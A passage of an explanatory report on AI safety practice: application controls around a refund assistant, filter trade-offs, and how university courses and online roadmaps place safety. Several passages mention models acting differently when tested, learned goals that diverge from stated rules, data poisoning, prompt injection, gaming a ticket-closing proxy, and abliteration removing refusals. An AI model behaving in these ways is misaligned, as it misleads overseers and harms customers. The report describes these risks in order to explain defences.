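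This is compatible with Anthropic's results. Kutasov and colleagues found that early alignment lasted through reinforcement learning that was itself aimed at harmlessness, while Baines and colleagues used later training that contradicted it. Both results suggest that developers can usefully start alignment early but can't complete it at that stage. Engineers who have learned that alignment happens only in the last stage of training are out of date, although that stage can undo the work of earlier ones.

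### What the controls around a model do

The developer of the shop's refund assistant can't do any of this, so she uses controls in the application layer. Suppose a customer asks for a $240 refund.

An input filter checks the message before the model receives it. It is usually a small classifier, a program that scores text for signs of abuse or danger and blocks anything above a set threshold. Some filters redirect requests instead. When Anthropic's classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the question to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

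The assistant then reads the message together with its instructions and the customer's order, and drafts a reply. An output filter checks the draft before the customer sees it. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares three common kinds of filter: a scoring service from a model provider, a small classifier trained for moderation, and a second language model that reads the draft and accepts or rejects it. The second language model can explain its decision, but typically takes five to ten times as long as a classifier.

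To issue the refund, the assistant has to send a request to the shop's payment software, and tool permissions determine whether the software carries out the request. These permissions can be a few lines of ordinary code that check whether the order belongs to this customer, whether the shop has already refunded it and whether the amount is within the assistant's limit. The checks don't depend on how persuasively the customer wrote or what the model concluded.

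Since $240 is above the shop's $100 limit, the request goes to a member of staff for approval. This works only if she has the time and information to judge it. Someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may soon approve them all. Approval is also more reliable when the software itself pauses for it than when the developer has only told the model to ask, because the model may fail to ask.

A monitoring system records messages, tool requests and refunds, and alerts someone when they look odd. It works after the event, so it can't prevent the first bad refund, but it can reveal a pattern that no check on a single message would find, such as fifty refunds of $99 in one night.

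Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many of an AI agent's safety and security rules ordinary code can enforce. They collected the rules for three kinds of agents: customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. Of the 126 rules that applied, code could enforce 93 (74%), nearly all with simple checks. An AI generated the medical rules for the study, and code could enforce only 34 of those 57, so the overall share might be different for rules that companies write themselves.

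Designers often put such rules in the model's instructions instead. In one widely used test, an airline agent could cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, because only the prompt prohibited it. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%, so a better model helps but doesn't solve the problem. Checks in code can block a forbidden action completely, and in the experiments the agents completed at least as many tasks with these checks as without them. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent gets a clear error message and can try something else.

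Code can't help enforce the other rules, such as keeping a neutral tone, not making things up, or judging whether a customer has really asked for compensation. For those, developers still depend on the model or on filters that can be wrong.

### What filters cost

Filters make mistakes, and determined people sometimes get past them. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells guardrails, judge a filter by the harm it misses, the harmless or useful material it blocks or spoils, and the delay it adds. They argue that reducing the missed harm always makes one of the other two worse.

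A filter that is accurate by most standards can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and misses 5, but it also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of the 1,094 blocked requests are therefore harmless.

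Now suppose the company adds another filter that also misses 5% of harmful requests. The combined miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the first filter misses, multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. If the filters' errors are independent, meaning that a request that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other harmful request to get past the other, the combined rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. With 100 harmful requests a day, about one would get through every four days. If the second filter misses half of what the first one missed, the combined rate is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%, which is ten times higher. If both always miss the same requests, the second filter adds no protection.

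Two filters that judge the same text, and may have been trained on similar examples, are unlikely to be fully independent. Adding a second filter also increases false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of 99,900 harmless requests a day, one filter alone blocks 999. If either filter can block a request and their errors are independent, the two together block about 1,988.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this trade-off. The company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it preferred many false alarms to delaying the launch by weeks or months. Even questions about symptoms or laboratory results switched users to a weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in its tests biology questions triggered the switch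 about 85% less often. The new version still blocks a lot of professional work in virology and drug development.

The 85% improvement suggests that Kuamr and colleagues overstate their case. A given filter faces this trade-off because a stricter threshold blocks more harmless content as well as more harmful content, but a better filter can reduce false alarms without letting much more harm through. Permission checks can avoid the trade-off altogether because they apply a rule to facts in a database rather than relying on a guess based on someone's wording.

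### The case for protecting the application

In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the model is often the wrong place to look for safety, whereas people who dislike the add-on picture tend to assume that safety inside the model is better. Their best-known example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into giving away passwords. A phishing email can read like an ordinary business email. The harm comes from the link or attachment and the sender's purpose, and the model that writes the text may have no information about either. A model that refused every request of this kind would be useless for normal office work. Email providers and web browsers are in a better position to stop the attack.

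*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that builds software for Singapore's government, similarly argues from practice that the relevant risks depend on the application. A company that makes aircraft parts may care little about hateful language but a lot about wrong technical figures, while the priorities for a companion chatbot are the reverse. The paper also cites research showing that adding document retrieval, or making small changes to a model's instructions, can make its answers less safe. The team therefore tests the complete application, much as a user would encounter it, and has tried this on two government chatbots. It stresses that such tests should supplement the model developer's own, not replace them.

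Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. With the previous generation, Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted partners who defend critical software. The company evidently considers the same model acceptable for some users but not others, and it handles the difference with an outer layer of safeguards. For this kind of misuse, describing safety as something around the model accurately reflects how a leading laboratory works.

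Defence in depth is a better argument for guardrails than the quality of any single one. It works best when the layers fail for different reasons. A second moderation filter may miss the same messages as the first, but a refund limit in the payment software applies whatever the message says. A shop whose chatbot issues refunds is probably better protected by one ordinary filter, a refund limit and a person who checks each day's refunds than by three excellent filters.

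Application controls still reach some dangers much better than others, as the table shows for the refund assistant.

| Hazard | What controls in the application can do | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of customer data | Give the assistant only the current customer's records; check its replies for personal details | Good |
| Offensive output | Filter replies | Good, with some errors |
| Unauthorised actions | Check identity, ownership and amount in code; require approval | Very good where a clear rule exists |
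| Poisoned training data | Limit the damage; watch for odd behaviour | Poor |
| A model that behaves differently when tested | Monitor real use as well as tests | Poor |
| Learned goals that differ from the intended ones | Limit what the assistant can do; review outcomes | Poor |

The controls do badly on the last three hazards because those hazards arise in training. Poisoned data, for example, is text planted to make a model misbehave. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, cite studies in which poisoning as little as 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that lasted through extensive fine-tuning. A developer who buys access to a finished model has to rely on its provider to have checked the training data.

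Models that can recognise a test are a problem for anyone who relies on evals. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. If the effects grew, the developer could run the refund assistant through a thousand practice conversations before launch and learn little about how it would treat real customers.

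Asking a model about its goals may not help much either. In the shipping experiment, one model followed the charter 90% of the time and another 13%, yet they gave much the same answers in conversation. Both models' answers described the rules correctly and ranked them above profit. The models differed only when they had to choose a crew.

The refund limit caps the loss on each unapproved refund at $100, whatever goal the assistant has learned. But an assistant that has learned to close tickets as fast as possible can still approve a $99 refund for every doubtful claim without exceeding its permissions.

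## What university courses teach about safety, and when

### Counting ethics in technical courses

*More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) examined 51 US courses, 31 devoted to AI ethics and 20 technical courses on AI or machine learning. Its title comes from the outline of a technical AI course at a US university, which listed ethics as something to discuss "if time allows" and didn't give it a class of its own. Two researchers read whatever course material was public, agreed on a list of topics, discussed the doubtful cases and counted how many courses included each topic.

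The 20 technical courses in this sample were unusual in mentioning ethics at all. They came from an earlier review by Saltz and colleagues of courses at 20 highly ranked computer science departments, where only 12% of technical courses mentioned anything related to ethics, even on a generous count. One course in the sample raised ethics on the first day, but most left it until the last two classes. Garrett and colleagues give no exact figure for "most", and for some courses they had only a short description. The courses came from only 12 universities and predate ChatGPT, and the researchers do not claim that their sample represents AI teaching as a whole.

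Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics in the technical courses. Garrett and colleagues suspect that instructors often treated them as mathematics. Three courses, for example, taught differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The ethics courses covered a wider range of topics. Bias appeared in 87% of them, automation and robots in 71%, and law and policy in 55%. About a quarter covered the future of AI, which could include superintelligence, and some discussed AI as a threat to human existence. A student in 2020 might therefore have heard about that threat in an ethics course, but probably not in a technical one.

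The researchers commended instructors for finding room for ethics in crowded technical courses, and suggested saving time by building social questions into existing assignments.

*AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) reports a much larger count, based on 3,395 computing syllabi from India's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions, as they stood in June 2025. Two researchers checked the listed topics and learning outcomes by hand for AI ethics, including under other names such as algorithmic fairness or the safety and security of intelligent systems. They found it in 75 syllabi (2.21%). About 45 of those courses (60%) gave it a single session, 15 gave it two, and 10 gave it a week of three to five sessions. Only five were entirely about AI ethics.

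The Indian figure of 2.21% is not comparable with the American 12%, because the American review covered courses in AI, machine learning and data science, while the Indian total seems to include computing courses of all kinds, many of which have little reason to discuss AI. The number of sessions is more informative because it describes only courses whose instructors had decided to include the subject. Even in those courses, most students got one session. Mittal and colleagues repeat the common complaint that ethics comes at the end of a course, but they did not record when in the term these sessions took place.

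Safety was a minor theme in these 75 courses. Privacy, law and data governance appeared in 42% of them, and accountability and policy in 32%. AI safety and robustness appeared in 12 courses (16%), or about one in every 280 syllabi in the collection. This category included resistance to attack, secure behaviour in real settings and safe reinforcement learning. Eight courses covered concerns specific to generative AI, a category that includes "value misalignment", misinformation and prompt injection.

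### What degrees require

Counts of technical syllabi can miss students who learn ethics in a separate course. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) looked at the requirements of whole degrees. They used a language model to search the websites of 569 universities, which produce 86% of US computer science graduates. About a third of the links their tools first found were wrong, so people checked and corrected them. By April 2026 the team had found 73 AI majors and 89 AI minors. A course on AI ethics was compulsory in 25 of the 66 majors (37.9%) and 21 of the 87 minors (24.1%) whose full requirements they could read.

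These figures are relatively high, because AI majors have few compulsory courses in common. A general AI course is compulsory in 92% of majors and machine learning in 77%. Deep learning, natural language processing and AI ethics come next, each required in slightly more than a third. US universities therefore require AI ethics about as often as deep learning, the method behind current language models. Minors have less room for an ethics requirement, since 59 of the 87 name only one compulsory course.

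Compulsory ethics courses are some of the best evidence that universities don't treat AI safety as an afterthought, but the requirement is for ethics in general. A course could meet it with a month on alignment or with a whole term on biased hiring software.

Professional bodies have also given the subject more weight. CS2023, a set of curriculum guidelines for computer science degrees from three professional societies, including the Association for Computing Machinery, allots 12 of its 270 core hours to AI, up from none in the 2013 edition, according to Muzny and colleagues. Five of the 12 AI units are in the core, including search, machine learning, and "applications and societal impact". Agents and natural language processing are outside the core, and no unit has safety or alignment in its title.

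The guidelines therefore treat the effects of AI on society as basic knowledge, but five units share the 12 hours. The guidelines are only recommendations, and Muzny and colleagues found no record of a university applying them to its whole curriculum.

### Whether students connect harms to engineering

A separate ethics course makes time for the subject but can also isolate it from engineering. Suppose students learn that a shop's AI assistant may wrongly refuse refunds to customers who write poor English. To fix this, they need to work out whether the cause is the model's training, the wording of its instructions or a test set that includes no such customers.

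Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, examined whether courses make this kind of connection. They started with courses at their own university, added others from public collections, and found 16 that met their criteria. So far they have mapped six in depth, noting the technical systems, harms and professional skills each course covers, and whether it links them.

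All six courses discussed harms such as bias, surveillance and misinformation, as expected, because the study included only courses that dealt with effects on society. *Computational Ethics for NLP* and *Human-Centered AI* traced harms to choices about data, models, design or evaluation. *Social Technology Design* examined content moderation and recommendation systems critically, but did not always trace the harm to a decision that an engineer could change. Courses with more technical depth tended to explain harms more clearly but gave less attention to governance and to the settings where people use the systems.

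The links were strongest where students worked on the system and its harms together in a case or project. Six courses are too few to show how common any of this is. The study still identifies links that a count of sessions would miss, because an instructor could mention harm every week without ever showing students what causes it.

University departments may contribute to the separation. Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022), in *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, used software to find groups of words that often occurred together in 166 AI ethics syllabi from around the world. They concluded that a course's content was related to the department that ran it, and summarised the pattern as "Build, Assess, and Govern". If technical departments teach building and others teach governing, students learn a division of labour similar to the one Widder and Nafus found among working engineers.

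### Why ethics counts say little about alignment

Counts of ethics teaching are a weak proxy for teaching about alignment, and they can overstate or understate it. A course on fairness and privacy may never cover whether a system has learned the goal its designers intended, while a course that never mentions ethics can teach the standard methods of alignment. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Advanced Natural Language Processing* (2026), the paper by Ouyang and colleagues that made RLHF famous is one of two main readings for a lecture on applications of reinforcement learning. The other is about training a model to reason. No lecture title or reading in the published schedule is specifically about ethics or safety, so a researcher searching for those words would probably miss the course.

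How weak the proxy is depends on the definition of safety. Many of the courses in these studies teach safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, which includes bias and privacy. But the counts provide almost no information about whether courses cover loss of control.

Public syllabi are not a random sample either. Garrett and colleagues took ethics courses from a list that instructors had filled in themselves. Javed and colleagues started from a later version of the same list, and Zare and colleagues also used it to find courses, so the three studies are not independent. Asking for more syllabi doesn't necessarily help. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) appealed for them at a conference and online for *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, but got very few replies. Most of the 24 syllabi they collected came from public websites.

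These counts could be too high, because instructors who publish their syllabi may be more interested in ethics than their colleagues, or too low, because a short course description can leave out a discussion that takes up half a class. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

### Where safety comes in courses on language models

Schedules give a better idea of how instructors order the material. The table compares eight courses on how language models work or how to build them. Two are Stanford University's CS336, in which students build a model from scratch, and CS224N, a broader introduction to language processing. The others are the University of Edinburgh's *ANLP*, Linköping University's *Understanding and Building Large Language Models* (2026), the University of Washington's *CSED 503, Spring 2026*, EPFL's *CS-552*, a language processing course at the University of Chicago, and the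 Carnegie Mellon course.

| Course | Post-training | Safety, ethics or risks |
|---|---|---|
| CS336, Stanford University, spring 2026 | Lectures 15 and 16 of 19 | "Alignment - multimodality", lecture 17; no title mentions safety |
| CS224N, Stanford University, winter 2026 | Lecture 8 of 19 | Social impacts and risks, lecture 16 |
| ANLP, University of Edinburgh, 2025–26 | Week 9 of 10 | Algorithmic bias, week 5 |
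| PhD course, Linköping University, spring 2026 | Lecture 5 of 10 | "Trustworthiness", one of four topics planned for lecture 10 |
| CSED 503, University of Washington, spring 2026 | Week 6 of 10 | Safety, week 8; ethics, week 9 |
| CS-552, EPFL, spring 2025 | Instruction tuning, week 7 or 8 of 14 | Bias, toxicity and disinformation, week 10 |
| Language processing, University of Chicago, early 2026 | Session 13 | "Alignment and Safety", session 17, the last before project presentations |
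| Advanced NLP, Carnegie Mellon University, spring 2026 | RLHF, lecture 17 of 23 | None listed |

When these courses include a session on safety, ethics or risks, it usually comes in the last third of the term, after post-training, so the critics are largely right about placement. The clearest exception is a University of Edinburgh course that covers algorithmic bias and linguistic discrimination a week before the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. A second Edinburgh course, *ATNLP*, covers safety and security in week 7 and ethics in week 8, before multimodal models and agents. The University of Mannheim's *Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) follows the usual pattern, with security and safety in the last lecture before project work.

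The schedules also show that "alignment" and "safety" can be separate subjects. Linköping teaches "aligning" halfway through the course, alongside fine-tuning and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). Washington teaches alignment with post-training in week 6 and safety with evaluation in week 8. Courses arranged like this present alignment as part of making a model and safety as something developers check afterwards.

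### Whether late means unimportant

A course may cover safety late simply because students need to learn other material first. To follow a lecture on preference training, they need to understand what a language model predicts, how fine-tuning changes it, and some reinforcement learning. CS336 roughly follows the order in which a company would build a model, so post-training comes near the end.

Teaching safety late in a course doesn't necessarily mean neglecting it, since important subjects such as agents and reasoning also come late. The second Edinburgh course covers agents in week 10, and Carnegie Mellon's last lecture is about improving a model's answers by using more computation to generate them. In CS336, the lecture on training models to reason comes after the one on RLHF.

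But prerequisites explain only part of the pattern. CS224N students learn about post-training in lecture 8 and could presumably follow a lecture on risks the same week, but the risks lecture comes eight lectures later. At Chicago the gap is four sessions. Edinburgh's schedule suggests that bias needs even less preparation, because students can understand that a model learns stereotypes from its training text before they know what a Transformer is. Even in the first week of a first programming course, a student designing the refund assistant could decide what it should be allowed to do.

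The argument from prerequisites is also weaker now that researchers do some safety work during pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from their training data, and students could learn about that as soon as they learn how developers collect text. CS336 has two lectures on data just before post-training, and its fourth assignment has students filter raw web pages to improve the model's performance, according to the course page. That one-line description doesn't present filtering as a safety measure, though students may also screen for harmful text.

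Safety topics taught at the end of a course are the easiest to drop when it runs behind. Washington keeps its final week free for advanced topics or "schedule catchup", which gives the ethics session some protection. Linköping's course plan put trustworthiness in the final lecture, together with reasoning, multimodal models and world models. The schedule the university later posted shows two cancelled lectures and a final one titled only "Multi-Modal LLMs", though the lecturer may still have talked about trustworthiness.

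Courses that cover safety late also have little time left for graded work on it. In CS224N, four assignments make up 48% of the grade, and the last is due a week before the lecture on risks. A final project makes up another 49%, and students can choose to do it on safety. EPFL's midterm, worth 30%, takes place before the session on bias and toxicity, and a project makes up the rest of the grade. Linköping's four labs cover preparing data, pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, and none is specifically about safety. Courses with a final exam, such as Edinburgh's and Chicago's, can still test whatever they have taught.

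### What students have to hand in

Whether a topic is graded is probably a better guide to how essential a course considers it than when it is taught. In Stanford University's CS336, for example, the last assignment has dealt with alignment since at least 2024, when students were told to annotate training examples, then "implement and apply RLHF to align the model". By 2025 this kind of work had moved into the *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025), which the staff called "entirely optional". In the 2026 version, students must still train a model to reason about maths problems, and the part on safety alignment methods is still optional.

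Both parts come at the same point in the term and require much the same background, so neither timing nor prerequisites can explain why only one is compulsory. Possible explanations other than indifference to safety are that the course is famously heavy on programming, that AI companies had shifted much of their own post-training towards reasoning, and that the methods overlap enough for someone who has done the maths part to learn the other quickly. Even so, a student can now finish every compulsory assignment in a course on building language models without testing whether her model will help someone commit a crime.

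The 2025 supplement gives students a fairly realistic introduction to the work. They start with a base version of Llama 3.1 and measure its factual knowledge, maths, quality as a chatbot and safety. They fine-tune it on conversations that include safety examples, then train it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. To test safety, they give the model harmful requests, such as how to hide income from the tax authorities, and use a larger model to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. Students also read ten answers labelled unsafe and say whether they agree, which is a useful lesson in how far to trust automatic grading.

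The exercise defines safety narrowly, however. The danger comes from a user with bad intentions, and the model passes if it doesn't give harmful answers. The refund assistant could get a perfect score and still misread the returns policy. So even students who choose the optional work mainly practise the kind of safety that a moderation filter also provides, though they build it into the model itself.

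Some courses require students to work on safety. In the default final project for CSE 5525 (2026), students apply supervised fine-tuning and alignment to a model with about a billion parameters, then examine the trade-offs between helpfulness, safety and robustness. They have to explain where alignment helped, where it did damage and why. Students who do this are less likely to think of alignment as a separate final step, because they see it change the model's other behaviour. Several universities also offer whole courses on AI safety, which don't appear in the schedules of general courses like these.

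CS224G, another Stanford course, is the closest match to an AI engineer's job, with teams developing products in a series of sprints. The 2026 schedule included a week 8 lecture called "AI Safety, Ethics & Guardrails", which covered constitutional AI, bias, privacy, misinformation, adversarial testing and regulation. Every team also had to submit a safety assessment, which is more than most of the other courses ask for. But the assessment was due two days after the lecture, on the same day that teams demonstrated near-final products. That left time to write down what could go wrong and perhaps add a filter, but not to reconsider what the product should be allowed to do.

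## Where roadmaps, bootcamps and certificates put safety

Many AI engineers never take a university course on language models and learn instead from free study plans, videos, paid online courses or preparation for certificate exams. Researchers have counted ethics sessions in university syllabi, but nobody seems to have done the same for these materials, so the evidence comes from a handful of individual plans. These plans change often, so the date of each version matters.

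### The AI engineer plan on roadmap.sh

The AI engineer plan on roadmap.sh covers safety before document retrieval and agents. In the November 2025 version, "AI Safety and Ethics" is the fourth of about ten blocks. It has 11 of the plan's roughly 120 topics, more than the block on agents.

Each topic leads to a short note with links to further reading. The two examples in *Prompt Injection Attacks*, a model revealing sensitive data and a model giving inappropriate responses, both involve text a model might write. Someone attacking the shop's refund assistant would more likely want it to take an action, such as paying out $500. Readers who follow the plan in order won't have reached agents yet, so they may not think of that.

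Another note, *Adding end-user IDs in prompts*, recommends in two sentences that developers send OpenAI an identifier for the customer with each request. This helps OpenAI detect abuse and give developers more useful feedback about policy violations. If somebody used the shop's assistant to write threats, OpenAI could trace them to one account instead of suspecting the whole shop. That protects OpenAI's service and the shop's access to it, but doesn't help a customer whose refund the assistant wrongly refuses.

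Most of the measures in the safety block also appear in OpenAI's own safety guide for outside developers, so the block's definition of safety is largely a model provider's view of what customers should do. The guide also recommends human oversight, but the roadmap has no topic on it, and the block on agents has no topic on permissions or approval. Alignment isn't a topic in the roadmap either, though the note on constraining inputs and outputs uses the word in passing.

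The order may have changed since then. According to roadmap.sh's *Changelog* (2026), the site revamped the plan in March to reflect a "shift toward Agentic AI" and rebuilt it in August with a section on context engineering, which means choosing the information a model receives with each request. Two learners published their own outlines between those revisions. *AI Engineer Roadmap*, from April, has nearly the same safety topics as before but lists moderation services in general instead of OpenAI's. The other, a June outline of the roadmap.sh plan, puts "AI safety & ethics" in a final group called "Safety & ops" and moves prompt injection to prompt engineering, though the learner may have chosen that order.

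Both outlines include the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, but neither has a topic on what an agent may do without human approval. If they reflect the March revision accurately, the site updated the plan to cover agents without updating how it covers safety to match.

In May 2025 roadmap.sh launched a separate roadmap for red teaming, the practice of testing AI systems for weaknesses and security flaws. The November version of its AI engineer roadmap recommends related roadmaps on data science, prompt engineering and data analysis, but not the red teaming one.

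### Seven plans side by side

Six other plans help show whether roadmap.sh is typical. The selection favours well-known free material with a public list of contents, but includes one paid course. It is not a random sample, so the proportions below are not estimates for the whole market.

Microsoft's *Generative AI for Beginners* is a free course of 21 lessons. *mlabonne/llm-course* (Labonne, 2023) has one track for "scientists", who train models, and another for "engineers", who build applications. freeCodeCamp's *AI Engineering Roadmap* is a one-hour video by Tatev Aslanyan of the training company LunarTech about what to learn by 2025. DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, has its own *AI Engineering Roadmap*. AlgoMaster's *Course Roadmap*, dated May 2026, describes a paid course. The oldest item is the 2022 edition of Full Stack Deep Learning, a course on building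 machine learning products, whose last session is *Lecture 9* (Frye, Le and Rachakonda, 2022).

The engineer track in Labonne's course appears in the table as it stood in an earlier version, which daily.dev's *mlabonne/llm-course* summarises.

| Plan and version | Name of unit | Position | Share | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roadmap.sh, November 2025 | "AI Safety and Ethics" | 4th of about 10 blocks | About 1 in 10 | Prompt injection, bias, privacy, adversarial testing, moderation, end-user IDs, limits on inputs and outputs |
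| Microsoft, version 3 | "Using Generative AI Responsibly"; "Securing Your Generative AI Applications" | Lessons 3 and 13 of 21 | 2 in 21 | Fair and harmless output; threats and defences |
| Labonne, scientist track, July 2026 | "Preference Alignment" | 5th of 8 units | 1 in 8 | Tone, toxicity, hallucinations, usefulness |
| Labonne, engineer track, earlier version | "Securing LLMs" | Last of 7 units | 1 in 7 | Security |
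| Frye and colleagues, October 2022 | "Ethics" | Last of 9 lectures | 1 in 9 | Alignment, fairness, accountability, data ownership, whether to build, existential risk |
| freeCodeCamp, for 2025 | AI ethics, safety and best practices | 6th of 7 items | 1 in 7 | Responsible development |
| DataTalks.Club, undated | "Operate the System" | Last of 6 stages | Part of 1 stage | Safety tests, guardrails, red teaming, governance |
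| AlgoMaster, May 2026 | No separate unit | Sections 6, 11 and 15 of 16 | 3 in 87 chapters | Prompt injection, human oversight, agent security |

### Early, late and spread out

Full Stack Deep Learning, freeCodeCamp, DataTalks.Club and Labonne's engineer track put safety last or next to last. In freeCodeCamp's video, only careers come after it. These four fit the critics' description, but the other three don't.

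Microsoft's *generative-ai-for-beginners* course is the clearest exception. It teaches responsible use in lesson 3, before students have studied prompts or built anything, and its repository still had that order in March 2026. An older example is the 2020 textbook for fast.ai's popular deep learning course, where data ethics is chapter 3 of 20.

Despite the early lesson, students don't always learn about a danger when it becomes relevant. Microsoft teaches function calling, which lets a model ask other software to do something, in lesson 11 and security in lesson 13. A student following the order could give an assistant access to the shop's payment software before learning how an attacker might exploit it. Microsoft labels lessons "Learn" if they explain an idea and "Build" if they also include code, and both safety lessons are labeled "Learn".

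AlgoMaster has no safety section, so a count of section headings would miss the three chapters it has on protections. Two of them are taught with the technology they concern. The chapter on defending against prompt injection is in the section on prompts, and "Human-in-the-Loop Patterns" is in the section on building agents. "Agent Sandboxing and Security" comes after students have finished the agents section and learned to put products into production and reduce their costs. (A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach.) Three chapters out of 87 is not much, but the refund assistant's developer would probably get more use out of the one on human approval than out of a general lesson on ethics.

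DataTalks.Club's roadmap puts evaluation at stage 3 of 6, before retrieval and agents. Learners build a set of representative examples, decide what counts as a pass and sort the failures into categories. DataTalks.Club argues that such tests belong early in a project, "not only after production launch", but its roadmap leaves safety tests until stage 6, along with monitoring, cost checks and plans for undoing a bad release.

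The argument for early evaluation also applies to safety. At stage 3, the shop's developer could test whether the assistant invents a returns policy or reveals another customer's address. By stage 6, she has built most of the product around how the assistant behaves in those cases.

The DataTalks.Club roadmap doesn't leave safety entirely to the end, but the part it covers earlier goes by another name. At stage 5, it expects an agent project to show permissions, time limits and tests that use stand-ins for the real tools. Those tests check the outcome, such as whether the right customer got the right amount, rather than the exact steps the agent took. The permissions matter for safety because permission checks were among the most reliable protections for the refund assistant. The roadmap also advises developers to avoid an agent when a simpler workflow will do.

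However, the same page ties safety to seniority. An entry-level engineer should be able to ship a small application, write an evaluation set and explain failures, and a mid-level engineer should be able to run a retrieval system or a constrained agent. Managing "security and governance tradeoffs" first appears at the senior level. The suggested final project includes monitoring, cost controls and notes on how to undo a release, but no safety tests, so learners could complete the portfolio without showing employers that they had checked for harm.

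A member of DeepLearning.AI's forum used the assistant Copilot to generate *AI Engineer Roadmap (Beginner‑Friendly)* and posted it there. The roadmap gives some idea of what has become conventional, though it is no guide to DeepLearning.AI's own courses. It arranges 13 courses over 16 to 17 months, starting with mathematics, and none is mainly about safety. "Responsible use" is part of a one-month course on language models, and safety comes up again in a two-week course on automated testing, the second to last in the sequence. One post is weak evidence, but its order is much like that of roadmaps written by people.

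Order matters less in a free online plan than in a university course, because no teacher enforces it. Microsoft tells students to "start wherever you like", and *Learn AI Engineering*, a free guide for beginners, suggests reading from top to bottom but also says there is no single correct order. A beginner who wants to build a chatbot quickly may skip lesson 3, or may look up prompt injection in her first week because a friend broke her demo.

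### What the plans mean by safety

Full Stack Deep Learning put alignment later in its course than most and had easily the broadest definition of it. Charles Frye gave the ethics lecture, the last of nine, in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT and before "AI engineer" was a common job title. Alignment was the first of the lecture's three themes, and he used the word for any conflict between "what we want and what we get".

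Frye traced many such conflicts to what he called the proxy problem. People often can't measure what they care about, so they optimise something they can measure instead. If the two are only loosely related, optimising the measure heavily can damage what they care about.

His first example came from the course's own project, a program that reads text in images. Training directly reduces the program's errors on examples it has already seen, but its developers care about errors on new images, which can start to rise while the training errors keep falling. He also described a factory that made machines for the chemical industry and turned down a cheaper and better design because planners measured the factory's output by weight.

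An engineer who understands this idea would have reason to worry about a refund assistant judged by how many tickets it closes, because closed tickets are only a proxy for satisfied customers.

The lecture's discussion of fairness shows why starting early may not be enough either. US courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its makers wanted it to be less biased than human judges, and made sure that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for every racial group. ProPublica later found that it still more often wrongly rated Black defendants as likely to be rearrested, and more often wrongly rated white defendants as unlikely to be.

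Researchers then showed that some disparity of this kind was mathematically unavoidable, because the common definitions of fairness conflict when groups have different rearrest rates. Frye added that rearrest was a poor proxy for crime, since it depends on whom the police choose to arrest. A filter on the program's output would not flag any single score.

He also asked students whether they should build a system at all, and advised them to keep asking this to narrow its scope. For the shop, the answer might be an assistant that explains the returns policy and leaves refunds to staff. None of the other six plans lists this question in its contents, though Microsoft's lesson on responsible use might cover it.

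Near the end, the lecture introduced existential risk through the thought experiment of a machine that remakes society to produce more paperclips. Students heard little about what an engineer could do to prevent this, and were mostly advised to read more, decide which harms to work on and follow the example of organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI. The ordinary cases were probably the most useful part of the lecture for working engineers. One was a review of machine learning papers on COVID-19, a quarter of which used data that taught models to tell children from adults instead of COVID from pneumonia.

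Labonne's course uses "alignment" much more narrowly. According to the July 2026 text of the *LLM course*, developers designed preference alignment to adjust a model's tone "and reduce toxicity and hallucinations", and now also use it to improve performance. The unit covers three algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The other two, PPO and GRPO, are forms of reinforcement learning that train the model using rewards for its own answers. The course teaches that DPO needs less computing power and suits chat models, while reinforcement learning suits reasoning models.

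This accurately describes what many companies do at that stage. But it presents alignment as a method for improving answers, so students may not ask whether the preferences are the right ones or whether the model has learned something else.

Some of the missing ideas appear elsewhere in the scientist track. The unit on pretraining mentions filters that remove "problematic content". The unit on evaluation includes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. This is Frye's proxy problem, though Labonne applies it to testing models. His last unit introduces interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and lists "abliteration", a technique best known for removing a model's refusals, as one application.

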